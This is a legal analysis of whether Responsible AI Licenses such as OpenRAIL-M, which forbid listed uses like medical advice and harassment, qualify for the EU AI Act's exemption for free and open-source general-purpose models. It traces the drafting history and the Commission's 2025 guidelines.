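# Responsible AI Licenses and the EU AI Act's exemption for free and open-source models

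## What OpenRAIL licences restrict and what the EU exemption gives

Responsible AI Licenses (RAILs) are licences for AI models, code or data that forbid a list of harmful uses. The AI Act, the EU's law on artificial intelligence (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689), exempts some developers from documentation duties if they release their model under a "free and open-source licence". Legislators did not define that phrase. According to *The EU AI Act* (2024), a guide for open-source projects by the law firm Orrick, this gives the European Commission some flexibility in interpreting it. People disagree about whether a RAIL can qualify.

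Suppose a university group in Canada trains a language model and puts its weights (the numbers, set in training, that determine how the model behaves) online. The licence lets anyone download the weights for free, alter them, share them and build a commercial product on them, but it forbids thirteen kinds of use, including harassment, impersonation and medical advice. Apart from that list, almost all the terms would be familiar to a programmer used to open-source software. The group must prepare two sets of documentation and appoint a representative in the EU unless EU law treats the licence as free and open-source.

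### How an OpenRAIL licence works

The thirteen prohibitions come from OpenRAIL-M, a general-use licence written by BigScience (2022), an open research collaboration on large language models. OpenRAIL is the permissive branch of the RAIL family of licences, and the M stands for "model".

Section 2 of the licence grants every user a perpetual, worldwide, royalty-free and irrevocable copyright licence to reproduce, sublicense and distribute the model and anything derived from it. Section 3 adds a patent licence, which ends if the user sues someone for patent infringement over the model. BigScience modelled these grants on permissive open-source licences, and they apply regardless of who the user is or whether the user makes money.

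Section 5 then withdraws some of this through a list of prohibited uses in an attachment. Most of the items describe a harm: exploiting minors, spreading verifiably false information in order to hurt others, harassment, impersonating people without their consent, or discrimination on legally protected grounds. One item covers any use that violates any applicable law. But several cover conduct that may hurt nobody. Users may not publish generated content without a clear notice that a machine produced it. Other items ban uses across a whole field, whatever the user's intentions. Users may not use the model to provide medical advice or interpret medical results, and the licence makes no exception for a hospital or for a system that performs well. They also may not generate information for use in the administration of justice, law enforcement, immigration or asylum processes.

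Under section 4(a), the pass-on clause, anyone who shares the model or a modified version must include the same use restrictions, as an enforceable provision, in the agreement that governs it. They can otherwise choose their own terms. RAIL Initiative's *BigScience Open RAIL-M License* explains that any type of licence or legal agreement is acceptable if it includes the use restrictions. A company could fine-tune the model and sell the result under a closed commercial contract, as long as the contract included all thirteen restrictions.

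BigScience's definitions make the clause broader than a reader might expect. "Distribution" includes offering the model through a website or a programming interface, so a firm that never shares the weights must still bind its customers to the use restrictions. "Derivatives" include a new model trained on the old one's outputs to perform similarly. The accompanying source code falls outside the use restrictions. Section 7 also reserves the licensor's right to restrict, remotely or otherwise, any use that breaches the licence, and requires users to make reasonable efforts to run the latest version. That right looks hard to exercise when the weights are on somebody else's computer.

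OpenRAIL licences resemble copyleft open-source licences, which require anyone who distributes a modified program to keep it under the same terms, so that later users have the same freedoms. But an OpenRAIL requires distributors to pass on only its prohibitions and lets them set the other terms.

In *From RAIL to Open RAIL*, the RAIL Initiative, the group behind the licences, defines a RAIL as a licence that restricts use and requires recipients to pass those restrictions on. It reserves the prefix "Open" for licences that also offer the model free of charge and let recipients re-license it as they choose. A "Research RAIL" bars commercial use. The licence for Llama 2, a language model from Meta, restricted use and also required companies with more than 700 million monthly users to obtain a further licence. Under the European Commission's (2025) non-binding guidelines on the Act, research-only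 terms and user thresholds disqualify a model from the exemption. The remaining dispute therefore concerns OpenRAIL, which departs from ordinary open-source terms mainly in its use restrictions.

### Origins and adoption

The RAIL Initiative began in 2019, and its first licences covered source code and finished software. The idea caught on in 2022, when the initiative helped BigScience write a licence for BLOOM, a multilingual language model with 176 billion parameters. BigScience then turned it into a general licence, OpenRAIL-M. Meanwhile, according to the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, Stability AI released the image generator Stable Diffusion under its own adaptation of the BLOOM licence. In *Open RAIL-M Is More Unclear Than Scary*, the lawyer Kyle Mitchell (2023) likens this history to that of the GNU General Public License, which also began as a set of licences for particular programs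 before its authors made it reusable.

*On the Standardization of Behavioral Use Clauses* (McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues, 2024) reports interviews with four developers who had released well-known projects under such licences, though this is a very small sample. A common theme was that they wanted to release their work openly but worried about what people would do with it. Without a ready-made licence, a small team often had to choose between releasing with no restrictions and not releasing at all.

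The same researchers counted licences on Hugging Face, a large public repository of AI models. RAILs covered 1% of licensed models in September 2022 (209 models), 10% in January 2023 and 24% in January 2024 (41,700 models), second to the Apache licence. Much of this was due to Stable Diffusion, since text-to-image models were the most common type to carry a RAIL. RAILs ranked fourth by downloads.

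McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues (2025) published a later count in *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence*. Of the 1.7 million models they examined, just under 650,000 had any licence. They put RAILs at 12.1% of models and open-source licences at 61.5%. These must be percentages of licensed models, because together they far exceed the licensed share of all models. On that reading, about 78,000 models carried a RAIL, nearly twice as many as in early 2024, though the share had halved.

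The two counts measure slightly different things. In 2024 the researchers counted Llama 2 separately, but in 2025 they treated any licence with use restrictions as a RAIL, including those of Llama and Google's Gemma. The share of RAILs in the narrower sense therefore probably fell by more than half, and neither figure counts OpenRAIL licences separately. Some developers have also moved away from use restrictions. The Chinese company DeepSeek attached them to its V3 model but released R1 under the MIT licence, which has none.

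The 78,000 figure is higher than the number of models whose legal position depends on the exemption, because many models on Hugging Face are modified versions of someone else's. The Commission treats a modifier as the provider of a new model only if the change is significant. Its rough test is whether the modification used more than a third of the computation that went into the original, and few modifications come close to that.

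### Why open source refuses use restrictions

The Open Source Initiative (OSI), the non-profit that approves open-source licences, judges them against its Open Source Definition. Under criterion 6, a licence must not restrict anyone from using the program in a specific field of endeavour. OpenRAIL-M's items on medicine and law enforcement impose such restrictions.

Even the mildest restriction on the list, a ban on illegal use, is hard to reconcile with the Open Source Definition. Under criterion 5, which protects persons and groups, the Open Source Initiative's *The Open Source Definition (Annotated)* allows a licence to warn users about export controls and remind them to obey the law, but not to incorporate the restrictions itself. By the same reasoning, a licence should not forbid illegal use, because that would make a breach of some other law a breach of the copyright licence too.

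The OSI justifies criterion 5 by saying that open source benefits most when the widest range of people can contribute, so no licence should lock anybody out. Use restrictions also create a practical problem, because developers assemble software from many parts and the restrictions accumulate. McDuff and colleagues, who favour RAILs, concede in their 2024 paper that a project built on code under the GNU licence may be unable to adopt an OpenRAIL, and that a project combining parts under different RAILs will most likely have to follow the stricter set.

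The OSI hosted a session called *Should OpenRAIL licenses be considered OS AI Licenses?* Under its current definition they don't qualify, and the licences' supporters hardly dispute this. In their 2025 paper, McDuff and colleagues call it obvious that use restrictions contradict the freedom to run software for any purpose, and they use the term RAIL to distinguish such licences from open-source ones. This doesn't settle what "open source" means in EU law, since the Act's exemption doesn't refer to the OSI or its definition.

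### What the exemption covers

These duties fall on providers of general-purpose AI models. A provider is whoever develops a model, or has it developed, and places it on the EU market under their own name, whether or not they charge for it. A general-purpose model is one that can competently perform a wide range of tasks. The European Commission's working test is whether a model took more than 10^23 arithmetic operations to train and can generate language, or images or video from text. That amount of training corresponds roughly to a model with one billion parameters trained on a large dataset, so BLOOM is well above the threshold.

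Articles 53 and 54 of the Act impose five main duties on these providers. A free and open-source release removes three of them.

| Duty | Provision | With the exemption |
|---|---|---|
| Keep technical documentation for the authorities | Article 53(1)(a) | Lifted |
| Inform companies that build the model into their own systems | Article 53(1)(b) | Lifted |
| Appoint a representative in the EU (providers outside the EU only) | Article 54 | Lifted |
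| Maintain a policy for complying with EU copyright law | Article 53(1)(c) | Remains |
| Publish a summary of the content used for training | Article 53(1)(d) | Remains |

The last two obligations still apply because publishing a model's weights does not necessarily reveal what data it was trained on or whether the developer respected copyright, according to the European Commission's *Recital 104* page, which reproduces the Act's explanatory text.

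A provider must meet three conditions to claim the exemption. First, the licence must be "free and open-source" and let people obtain, use, alter and pass on the model, according to the text on the European Commission's *Article 53* page. Recital 102 adds that users must be able to do these things "freely". Second, the provider must not monetise the model. Third, the weights and information on the model's architecture and use must be public. The consolidated text of 27 July 2026 shows that the wording of Article 53 has not changed since 2024, although the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) revised other parts of the Act that month.

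An OpenRAIL model should meet the exemption's conditions on monetisation and public information with little difficulty, but it is less clear whether its licence qualifies. OpenRAIL-M grants its rights at no charge, and a provider can sell optional support without losing the exemption. The provider could still lose it by, for example, hosting the model only on a website that carries paid advertising, which the Commission counts as monetisation. The provider must also publicly describe at least the model's inputs and outputs, its capabilities and limitations, and the technical means needed to integrate it.

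Whatever their licence, the exemption excludes general-purpose models with systemic risk, the Act's class for the most powerful models. The Act presumes that a model belongs to this class if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a hundred times the lower threshold, and the Commission can also designate models below that figure. A separate exemption in Article 2(12) covers AI systems, meaning finished applications rather than models, but Osborne (2025) shows in *What Open Source Developers Need to Know about the EU AI Act* that it applies only to systems posing minimal or no risk.

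### What a provider loses if the licence does not qualify

The Canadian group could still publish its model lawfully. What it would lose is relief from three duties, and these are not equally heavy.

The technical documentation must cover the model's architecture, training process, training and testing data, evaluation results, and the computing resources and energy used. The provider must keep it up to date throughout the model's life, and the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, can ask for it at any time. The second set of documents goes to companies that build on the model. It requires less extra work than it appears to, because a provider claiming the exemption must already publish the architecture, the capabilities and limitations, and the instructions for integration. The main addition is information about the type of data used, where it came from and how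 the developers selected it.

For a small team outside the EU, the representative may well be the greater burden. Under Article 54, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, the provider must give the representative a written mandate before the model reaches the EU market. The representative must verify that the documentation exists and that the provider has met its other obligations, keep a copy for ten years, and answer to the AI Office. If the representative has reason to think the provider is breaking the rules, it must resign and tell the AI Office why. A volunteer project with no legal department would have to find someone willing to do this, and probably pay them.

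A provider that wrongly claims the exemption also risks a fine. Under *Article 101* of the Act, the European Commission may fine a provider that intentionally or negligently infringes the Act up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a university group with little or no turnover, the ceiling is €15 million, though any fine must be proportionate. The Commission has held this power since 2 August 2026. Providers of models that were on the market before 2 August 2025, such as BLOOM and the original Stable Diffusion, have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

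The group could easily remove the doubt about its licence by dropping the list of forbidden uses and releasing the same weights under the Apache licence, with the same public information and no charge. Under a strict reading of "free and open-source", therefore, developers who forbid harmful uses take on paperwork they could avoid by forbidding nothing.

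## How the Act came to leave "free and open-source licence" undefined, 2021 to early 2025

The phrase "free and open-source licence" entered the Act two years into its drafting. The Commission's proposal of April 2021 did not mention open source. It regulated finished AI systems according to the risk of their use and had no rules for general-purpose models. The Council, which represents the member states' governments, extended the text to general-purpose systems in late 2022, again without mentioning open source. Open Future, a European digital policy group, warned in *Undermining the foundation of open source AI?* (2023) that the extension could deter people from developing general-purpose models in the open.

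### Parliament's exemption and the final deal

The European Parliament wrote the first exemption. In June 2023 it voted that the Act should not apply to "AI components" under free and open-source licences, unless a provider marketed them as part of a system that was high-risk, prohibited or subject to special transparency duties. But the exemption excluded every foundation model, Parliament's term for roughly what the final Act calls a general-purpose AI model (Kazeeva, 2026, *Perspectives for Open Source AI*), so the developers of a model like BLOOM would have gained nothing from it, whatever licence they chose.

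Much of the final wording comes from the recitals to these amendments, which the European Parliament (2024) later published in the EU's Official Journal. Recitals are the explanatory paragraphs at the front of an EU law, which courts use to interpret the articles but not to override them. Parliament wrote that free and open-source software may add €65 billion to €95 billion to the EU's GDP, and encouraged developers to publish model cards, short documents describing a model. It also wrote that free and open-source licences allow users to "run, copy, distribute, study, change and improve" software, data and models. The Free Software Foundation, the non-profit behind the GNU licences, uses the same six verbs in the same order in its definition of free software. The foundation's definition also spells out a freedom to run the program "for any purpose", which Parliament left out.

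Carlos Muñoz Ferrandis, who worked for both the RAIL Initiative and Hugging Face, expected the Act itself to make use restrictions more common. In *Deciphering Open Source in the EU AI Act* (2023), he observed that developers still released most models under ordinary open-source licences such as Apache and MIT. But both the Council and Parliament wanted to require restrictions on how people could use general-purpose and foundation models, and he thought developers would respond by writing new licences. He saw early signs of this in licences such as an OpenRAIL licence from the BigCode project and Meta's licence for Llama 2. If he was right, the Act would have pushed developers to adopt clauses that might disqualify them from an open-source exemption.

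The final Act does not match his prediction. A provider must describe its use policies in the documentation, but neither Article 53 nor Article 54 requires it to forbid any uses. Drafts of a code of practice came closer to what he predicted a year later.

According to Kazeeva, in September 2023 Meta asked lawmakers to widen the exemption by no longer excluding foundation models and by covering "similarly permissive licences" alongside free and open-source ones. Under Meta's wording, a licence would have qualified if it gave open access to the model, furthered collaboration and innovation, and let people use, copy and modify the model. OpenRAIL-M would very probably have met that test. The final Act resembles Meta's first request, since the exemption now covers general-purpose models without systemic risk, but it omits the extra category of licences. This is modest evidence for a narrow reading,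 because Meta presumably doubted that the existing phrase covered its own licence, or it would have had little reason to ask. But lawmakers can ignore a lobbyist's amendment for many reasons, so the omission doesn't show what they thought the remaining words meant.

Parliament and the Council reached a deal in December 2023. Models got less relief than Parliament had planned for components. Articles 53(2) and 54(6) lift particular duties but leave the provider subject to the rest of the Act. The French open-source consultancy inno3 calls this regime hastily designed in *Open Source and AI* and says that lawmakers borrowed its concepts from software licences. Kazeeva also suggests that the late arrival of the exemption may explain the missing definition. That explanation fits models better than the exemption as a whole, which had been in Parliament's text for a year by the time the Act became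 law.

In the forum discussion of the Open Source Initiative's *Ensuring Open Source AI thrives under the EU's new AI rules*, a member of its policy staff named Jordan, who previously worked for the EU, writes that he was responsible for creating the exemption and that nobody knew at the time what open-source AI meant. This is one person's recollection, and his employer has a stake in how the term is defined. But it is consistent with the text of the Act, whose drafters seem to have taken the meaning of the software term for granted and hoped it would carry over to AI.

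### What recital 102 adds

Article 53(2) requires a free and open-source licence "that allows for" access to the model and its use, modification and distribution. The list may explain the term, so that any licence allowing those four things is free and open-source. OpenRAIL-M allows all four, with exceptions. Or the term and the list may be separate requirements, in which case "free and open-source" must add something, most obviously its established meaning among programmers. Lawyers usually prefer a reading that gives every word an effect, which slightly favours the second.

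Recital 102 gives more detail, describing software, data and models that users can "freely access, use, modify and redistribute". Under the recital, a licence should "also" count as free and open-source when it allows the six activities on Parliament's list, provided that users credit the original provider and respect "identical or comparable terms of distribution". These conditions are attribution, which nearly all open-source licences require, and copyleft.

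Kazeeva finds the word "also" confusing. It implies that the recital has already given a definition, but the sentence just before it concerns publishing the weights and information about the model. Taken literally, this would let providers qualify either through publication or through the licence, whereas Article 53(2) requires both. The difficulty mostly disappears if "also" refers back to the recital's opening sentence. A licence would then qualify if it let users freely access, use, modify and redistribute the model, even if it required credit and copyleft.

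That reading is awkward for OpenRAIL. The drafters evidently thought that even attribution, the mildest of conditions, needed express permission, and neither of the two conditions they listed as acceptable is a ban on certain uses. The words "comparable terms of distribution" allow a licensor to require people to pass terms on, and a defender of OpenRAIL could argue that they cover its pass-on clause. But they don't show that the terms may forbid people from using the model in medicine, and under the recital users should still be able to use it "freely".

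"Freely" is itself ambiguous. It could mean without charge, without asking permission or without limits on purpose, and OpenRAIL-M satisfies the first two.

### Downing's case that OpenRAIL might qualify

The lawyer Kate Downing examined the wording in a February 2024 post called *Choose Your Own Adventure*, after the political deal but before the final vote. The post now carries a note that later guidance changes some of its conclusions, so it is best read as an analysis of the text alone.

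She began by arguing that the Act's term fits no existing definition, and there is good support for this. The OSI and the Free Software Foundation both allow people to sell software, while recital 103, as reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 103*, denies the exemption to components that a provider monetises. Strictly, though, that passage limits who can use the exemption, but does not specify what the licence must contain.

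Other EU laws contain passages similar to recital 102, which help somewhat in interpreting "free and open-source licence". Interoperable Europe's *Overview of EU legislation on free and open source software* (2024), from a Commission portal for public administrations, lists these passages alongside recital 102, which it treats as a definition.

| EU text | What it provides on use |
|---|---|
| Commission decision on open-source licensing (2021) | Reuse permitted "for all specified uses" |
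| Interoperable Europe Act, Article 2(12) | Reuse permitted "for all uses" |
| Cyber Resilience Act, recital 18 | "All rights" to make the software freely usable |
| Product Liability Directive, recital 14 | Users can "freely" use the software |
| AI Act, recital 102 | Users can "freely" use the software, data or model |

The Interoperable Europe Act, which concerns software in the public sector, dates from March 2024, the month in which Parliament voted for the AI Act. OpenRAIL-M would fail its definition of an open-source licence, which requires permission "for all uses". Opponents of use restrictions can argue that this is what EU lawmakers understand open source to mean. Downing's side can answer that lawmakers knew how to write "for all uses" and didn't do so in the AI Act. Lawmakers also didn't reuse the 2021 decision's wording, which defers to bodies like the OSI by defining a "standard"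 open-source licence as one that open-source organisations generally recognise. Most likely, different people drafted these texts, and few of them had licences like OpenRAIL in mind.

Downing next argued, correctly, that nothing in the Act expressly forbids use restrictions. This is the strongest textual argument for her position, because the drafters expressly excluded monetised components and models with systemic risk and could have excluded restricted licences too. But the recital's short list of acceptable conditions counts against her reading, and a reader who thinks "free and open-source" already rules out use restrictions would see no need for an express ban.

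She then turned to the purpose of the law. The exemption has narrower aims than the Act as a whole, which exists largely to prevent harm from AI. It would be odd for the Act to penalise licences that forbid harm, but Recital 102 justifies the exemption by the contribution of open release to research, innovation and growth, and by the transparency that comes from publishing weights and information about the model. OpenRAIL does as well as any other licence on transparency, because a list of banned uses doesn't hide anything about the model. It does somewhat worse on innovation, because a start-up cannot build a diagnostic tool on a model whose licence bans interpreting medical results. The Act itself lets companies sell high-risk medical AI that meets its safety requirements, so OpenRAIL-M is stricter here than the law it is said to support.

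Bruce Perens, who drafted the Open Source Definition, raised an older objection in an essay that Kazeeva quotes. He argued that licences don't need to prohibit crime, since criminal law applies regardless. This counters the case for clauses that merely repeat the law, but not the case for OpenRAIL-M's restrictions on lawful conduct. Those restrictions, however, are the hardest clauses to reconcile with "freely use".

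Downing conceded that some lawmakers may have wanted a narrow exemption. The drafting history supports this, since Parliament at first gave foundation models no relief. Lawmakers' reluctance to grant the exemption weighs against reading it broadly.

### Copyright or contract

Downing also doubted that copyright protects model weights. EU copyright law protects works that reflect their authors' free and creative choices. People make many choices when they design a model and select its data, but a training program sets the billions of numbers that make up the weights.

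If she is right, an OpenRAIL licence for weights is really a contract. Someone who copies a copyrighted work outside the licence's terms infringes the owner's right even if they never agreed to those terms, but a contract binds only the people who entered into it. The pass-on clause therefore matters much more, because the restrictions survive only if each distributor binds the next recipient. If one user reposts the weights without any terms, that user has broken the contract, but a stranger who downloads the copy may owe the original developer nothing.

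Article 53(2) requires a "licence" but does not specify that it must rest on copyright, so the exemption may not depend on whether copyright covers model weights. If weights fall outside copyright, the Apache and MIT licences have the same problem as OpenRAILs, and nobody suggests that this disqualifies them. In practice, though, an unenforceable Apache licence frees users from little more than a duty to keep some notices, whereas an unenforceable OpenRAIL no longer restricts use at all.

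### The OSI's definition

In October 2024, two months after the Act entered into force, the OSI released its *Open Source AI Definition*, which it had been developing since 2022. The definition requires four freedoms: to use a system "for any purpose" and without asking permission, to study it, to modify it and to share it. The developer must also release the parameters, the complete code for training and running the system, and enough information about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. Critics mostly objected that the OSI did not require developers to release the data itself.

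OpenRAIL fails the first freedom in the OSI's definition, which is to use a system for any purpose. Wolters Kluwer's *Open Source Artificial Intelligence Definition 1.0*, a post on its copyright blog, finds RAIL terms "arguably at odds" with accepted definitions of open source and describes the OSI's definition as close to Article 53(2). Kazeeva likewise finds that the Act and the OSI largely agree on users' freedoms. But the Act omits the OSI's phrase "for any purpose", and neither comparison addresses this difference, which matters most for OpenRAIL.

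Recital 104 lets a release qualify without the detailed account of training data that the OSI demands, so a model can satisfy the Act and fail the OSI's test. The Act therefore cannot simply have adopted the OSI's view of open-source AI, which did not yet exist when the Act was written. This helps Downing's argument less than it first appears to, because the OSI's 2024 definition was new mainly in its treatment of data, code and weights. The OSI's rule against restricting fields of use had applied to software for decades, and anyone who looked up "open-source licence" in 2023 would have found it.

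Kazeeva worries that a vague term will encourage "openish" models, released on nearly open terms by developers who want the benefits of the name. inno3 similarly complains that some developers call their models open while imposing restrictive use clauses. Lawyers who met at the 2024 conference of EOLE, a European network on open-source law, also found the Act's term unclear, although they did not consider licences with field-of-use limits open source. If anything, the critics are concerned that the wording may be loose enough to let in licences such as OpenRAIL, so their criticism does not show that OpenRAIL falls outside the exemption.

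### The fight over mandatory use policies

The Act also called for a code of practice, voluntary rules that providers of general-purpose models can follow to show that they comply. The first draft required providers to adopt acceptable use policies, which tell users what they may do with a model, and to prohibit certain uses. This was roughly what Muñoz Ferrandis had expected.

The Open Source Initiative (OSI), which took part in the drafting, objected that the requirement conflicted with criterion 6 of its Open Source Definition, so a developer would have to choose between following the code and being open source. The second draft was no better, so the OSI and like-minded organisations wrote to the chairs. The third draft, of 11 March 2025, made the policies optional and no longer required open-source developers to prohibit certain downstream uses. According to Jordan's forum post, the policies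 became optional for every general-purpose model, open or closed.

The OSI also argued that such restrictions cannot be enforced, because a downstream user can remove or ignore them. Jordan noted that a company running a model as an online service can enforce a policy, presumably by cutting off customers who break it, but has almost no means of doing so once people run the model on their own machines. This is a serious weakness in OpenRAIL as a safety measure, but it has little bearing on the exemption, because Article 53(2) concerns what a licence allows, and attribution clauses are also hard to enforce.

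Jordan added that it makes no sense to copy restrictions that already exist in law into everyone's licences. This objection applies to only some of OpenRAIL-M's restrictions, because others, such as its ban on medical advice, go beyond existing law.

The OSI won the argument that nobody should have to impose use restrictions, but the third draft left open whether a developer who chooses to impose them can still claim the exemption. The episode does make it less attractive to read "free and open-source licence" as excluding use restrictions, because the first two drafts would then have pressed developers to adopt terms that disqualified them from relief under the same Act.

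### The letter of April 2025

On 10 April 2025, 31 members of the European Parliament wrote to Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology. In their letter, available as the Open Source Initiative's *Mislabelling of Open Source AI and consequences for enforcement* (2025), they stated that Parliament had meant to exempt AI under licences that let anyone use, study, modify and share it "without restrictions on user or use case". The signatories came from five political groups and included one independent; 18 were Social Democrats. Brando Benifei, one of the two members who had led Parliament's work on the Act, also signed.

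Read literally, this wording excludes OpenRAIL. It was also the most direct written statement any lawmakers had made that they intended the exemption to be narrow, and Benifei's signature gives it some weight. But the phrase about users and use cases appears neither in Parliament's 2023 exemption and its recitals nor in the final Act. The MEPs were also writing a year after the vote, and courts interpret the text a legislature adopted, not its members' later recollections. Their description fits the exemption for AI systems, under which the Act largely ceases to apply, better than it fits Article 53(2). In 2023, Parliament's position was that foundation models should have no exemption under any licence.

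The MEPs complained that Meta forbids people from using Llama to train other AI systems and makes highly successful businesses negotiate a special licence. They described these terms as "intended to prevent the emergence of competition", and they also objected to missing code and missing information about training data. They did not mention OpenRAIL or any clause against harassment or discrimination. Banning such uses does not protect an OpenRAIL-M licensor from competitors, so the MEPs' reasons apply only weakly to that licence, even though their general rule would cover it.

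They asked the Commission to declare that systems with restrictions like Meta's are not open source under the Act, and to consider issuing guidance on the term. A draft of the guidance followed later that month.

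## The Commission's draft and final guidelines, April to July 2025

The AI Office opened a public consultation on 22 April 2025, twelve days after the MEPs' letter, and closed it a month later. The European Commission's working paper, *Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission Guidelines*, explained in section 3.3.2 when a licence would count as free and open-source, and OpenRAIL would not have qualified. The final guidelines of 18 July keep most of that section but add a paragraph under which OpenRAIL may qualify.

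### The April draft

The draft defined the access, use, modification and distribution that Article 53(2) requires a licence to allow. Anyone had to be able to obtain and modify the model without payment "or other restrictions". The licence had to guarantee that the provider would not use its intellectual property rights to restrict use of the model or charge for it. The provider could attach conditions to use only to secure credit for itself or to keep the terms of distribution identical or comparable. Conditions on distribution were limited to the same two purposes.

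Both purposes come from recital 102, which leaves some room to argue that other conditions are also acceptable. The draft ruled out that argument by using the word "only".

A ban on using a model for harassment or medical advice serves neither purpose, though OpenRAIL's pass-on clause might count as a comparable term of distribution. The AI Office had therefore reached the same result as the MEPs on use restrictions.

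### What changed by July

The Commission showed member states a revised version on 30 June and took advice from a pool of experts, according to its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025). The final text differs from the draft in several places, mostly in providers' favour.

| Subject | April draft | July guidelines |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Free to anyone, without other restrictions | The same, but providers may take reasonable safety measures, such as verifying users |
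| Use | Limits only for credit and comparable terms of distribution | The same rule in paragraph 80, but paragraph 84 allows some safety-oriented limits |
| Modification | Free to anyone, without other restrictions | The same |
| Distribution | Limits only for credit and comparable terms of distribution | "Limited conditions", which "often" means only credit |
| Paid technical support | Counts as monetisation, except between microenterprises | Acceptable if optional |

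Two of these changes, on access and on use, allow for safety concerns, so paragraph 84 is hard to dismiss as a drafting error.

The Commission doesn't say who asked for paragraph 84, or why it agreed. It does explain another change in a footnote: it raised the training threshold for general-purpose models because the earlier figure rested partly on models that non-commercial groups had trained purely for research. Paragraph 84 has no obvious source in the published consultation replies either. AFME, a trade association for European financial markets, asks for clear definitions of open source in its reply, *Commission guidelines to clarify the scope of the general purpose AI rules*, but that isn't a request for a safety exception.

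### The rule on use

Paragraph 77 describes free and open-source licensing as using copyright to spread a model widely and encourage further development. OpenRAIL-M broadly fits that description. But under paragraph 78 a licence fails if it lacks any one of the rights to access, use, modify and redistribute the model, so whether OpenRAIL-M qualifies depends on what the right of use includes.

Paragraph 80 of the final guidelines keeps the draft's guarantee that the provider will not use intellectual property rights to restrict use or charge for it. It adds that the licence should allow use "without any restrictions besides restrictions ensuring attribution and distribution" on the same or comparable terms.

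The mention of intellectual property suggests a way for OpenRAIL licenses to qualify for the exemption. If copyright doesn't protect model weights, as Kate Downing suspected, then a ban on certain uses binds people only as a contract. The provider could promise never to assert its intellectual property rights against a user and still enforce the ban under the contract.

This argument fails because the sentence about "any restrictions" is not limited to intellectual property, and paragraph 77 defines a licence as permissions granted "under specified terms and conditions", which would include contractual ones. The argument would also let a provider write a research-only clause as a contractual promise and claim the exemption, although paragraph 83 expressly disqualifies such clauses. Only paragraph 84 offers a basis for OpenRAIL's restrictions.

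### Redistribution and the disqualifying terms

Under paragraph 82, people who pass the model on should be able to modify it and release the result under different terms, including closed commercial ones. This does not exclude copyleft licences, which are designed to prevent such relicensing, because the paragraph preserves any restriction acceptable under paragraph 80, including a duty to keep the same or compatible copyright terms. Slaughter and May's *What do the open source exemptions for GPAI models mean for you?* says that, in practice, a licence can allow closed-source versions and still count as open source.

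The proviso mentions paragraph 80 but not paragraph 84. On a strict reading, a provider could impose a safety restriction on those who download the model from it but could not require them to pass the restriction on. That would defeat most of the restriction's purpose, since it would lapse as soon as one of them redistributed the model. It would also be strange to let a licensor require every term to carry over, as copyleft does, but not to let it require this of only a few. The best argument for the strict reading is that paragraph 80 refers to "copyright terms", and a ban on a particular use may not be one. The text leaves a gap, but the more lenient reading makes better sense of it.

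Paragraph 83 gives four examples of terms that disqualify a licence:

- limits to non-commercial or research-only use
- bans on distributing the model or its components
- restrictions that depend on the number of users, such as a duty to get another licence above a certain number of monthly users
- requirements to obtain separate commercial licences for specific uses

Llama 2's user threshold falls under the third of the Commission's four examples. OpenRAIL-M contains none of them. The four restrictions mostly protect a provider's business and none is aimed at preventing harm, which suggests the Commission was chiefly worried about commercial restrictions. This is weak support for OpenRAIL, though, because the list isn't exhaustive. It also omits Meta's ban on using Llama to train other AI systems, but that ban still fails paragraph 80, and it's hard to see a safety purpose that could justify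 it.

### The tests in paragraph 84

Most of paragraph 84 is uncontroversial. Users must comply with a licence's terms and conditions, such as crediting the original creators. A sentence absent from the April draft adds that a licence "must generally permit use for any purpose", but that licensors may include "specific, safety-oriented terms" that reasonably restrict certain uses.

The word "generally" implies that use is permitted by default, so a licence has the right structure if it permits everything except named uses, but not if it permits only approved ones. The Commission sets no limit on the number of exceptions, but a long enough list would presumably make the permission too narrow to count as general.

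The terms must also be specific and aimed at safety. A ban on designing pathogens meets both requirements. A ban on "unethical" use is too vague, and a ban on building competing products is not aimed at safety, whatever reasons the provider gives.

The restricted use must be in an application or domain where it "would pose a significant risk to public safety, security, or fundamental rights". The Commission departs from the Open Source Definition by allowing restrictions on domains. It doesn't define a significant risk. The Act's lists of prohibited and high-risk uses would be an obvious standard, but paragraph 84 doesn't refer to them.

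Orrick paraphrases the test as covering uses that "could" pose a significant risk to interests "like health, security and safety". The Commission wrote "would", which requires more than a possibility, and it did not mention health. The omission may be deliberate, since the guidelines elsewhere describe the Act's aim as protecting "health, safety, and fundamental rights", but it may also be an accident. Anyone defending a restriction on medical uses would have to argue that public safety includes health.

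Restrictions must be proportionate to the risk. In EU law, this usually depends on whether a measure helps to achieve its aim and whether a milder one would be enough. For example, a licence might forbid any use of a model in running a power grid. If the danger comes from letting the model operate switches unsupervised, banning that use would be enough. The broader clause would also stop engineers from using the model to summarise maintenance reports.

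The OSI's complaint that use restrictions are unenforceable on open models is somewhat more persuasive here, because a clause that users can ignore may not mitigate much risk. It won't stop a criminal, but it may deter a hospital or an insurer, which has lawyers and something to lose. The clause's value therefore probably depends on who is likely to cause the harm.

Finally, the criteria must be objective and non-discriminatory, and must not "unfairly target specific categories of users or other actors". A clause that describes an activity is safer than one that names a kind of person or company. The word "objective" also suggests that a licensor's sincere belief in a danger isn't enough to justify a restriction.

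### Paragraph 80 against paragraph 84

A licence whose only restriction is a ban on using the model to design biological weapons fails paragraph 80, because the ban secures neither credit nor comparable terms of distribution. The same licence passes paragraph 84 about as easily as any licence could, and the Commission can't have intended both results.

The simplest solution is to treat paragraph 84 as an exception to paragraph 80. Lawyers commonly let a specific provision prevail over a general one, and paragraph 84 is the more specific of the two. Its wording also fits, since it states a general rule ("while the licence must generally permit") and then departs from it. Paragraph 79 has the same structure: anyone must be able to obtain the model without restrictions, "however" the provider may take reasonable safety measures. The Commission also added the sentence in paragraph 84 after consulting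 on a draft without it, so it presumably meant to change something.

The opposite solution, which has some textual support, is to read paragraph 84 as limited by paragraph 80. The drafters did not make paragraph 80 expressly subject to paragraph 84, although they did include a cross-reference in paragraph 82. Paragraph 84 also begins with "Aside from the rights described above", which suggests that it concerns terms other than the right of use.

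But under this reading, the new sentence would have almost no effect, because terms that may only secure credit and comparable terms of distribution aren't safety terms. The sentence must be about use, because it expressly lets licensors "restrict usage".

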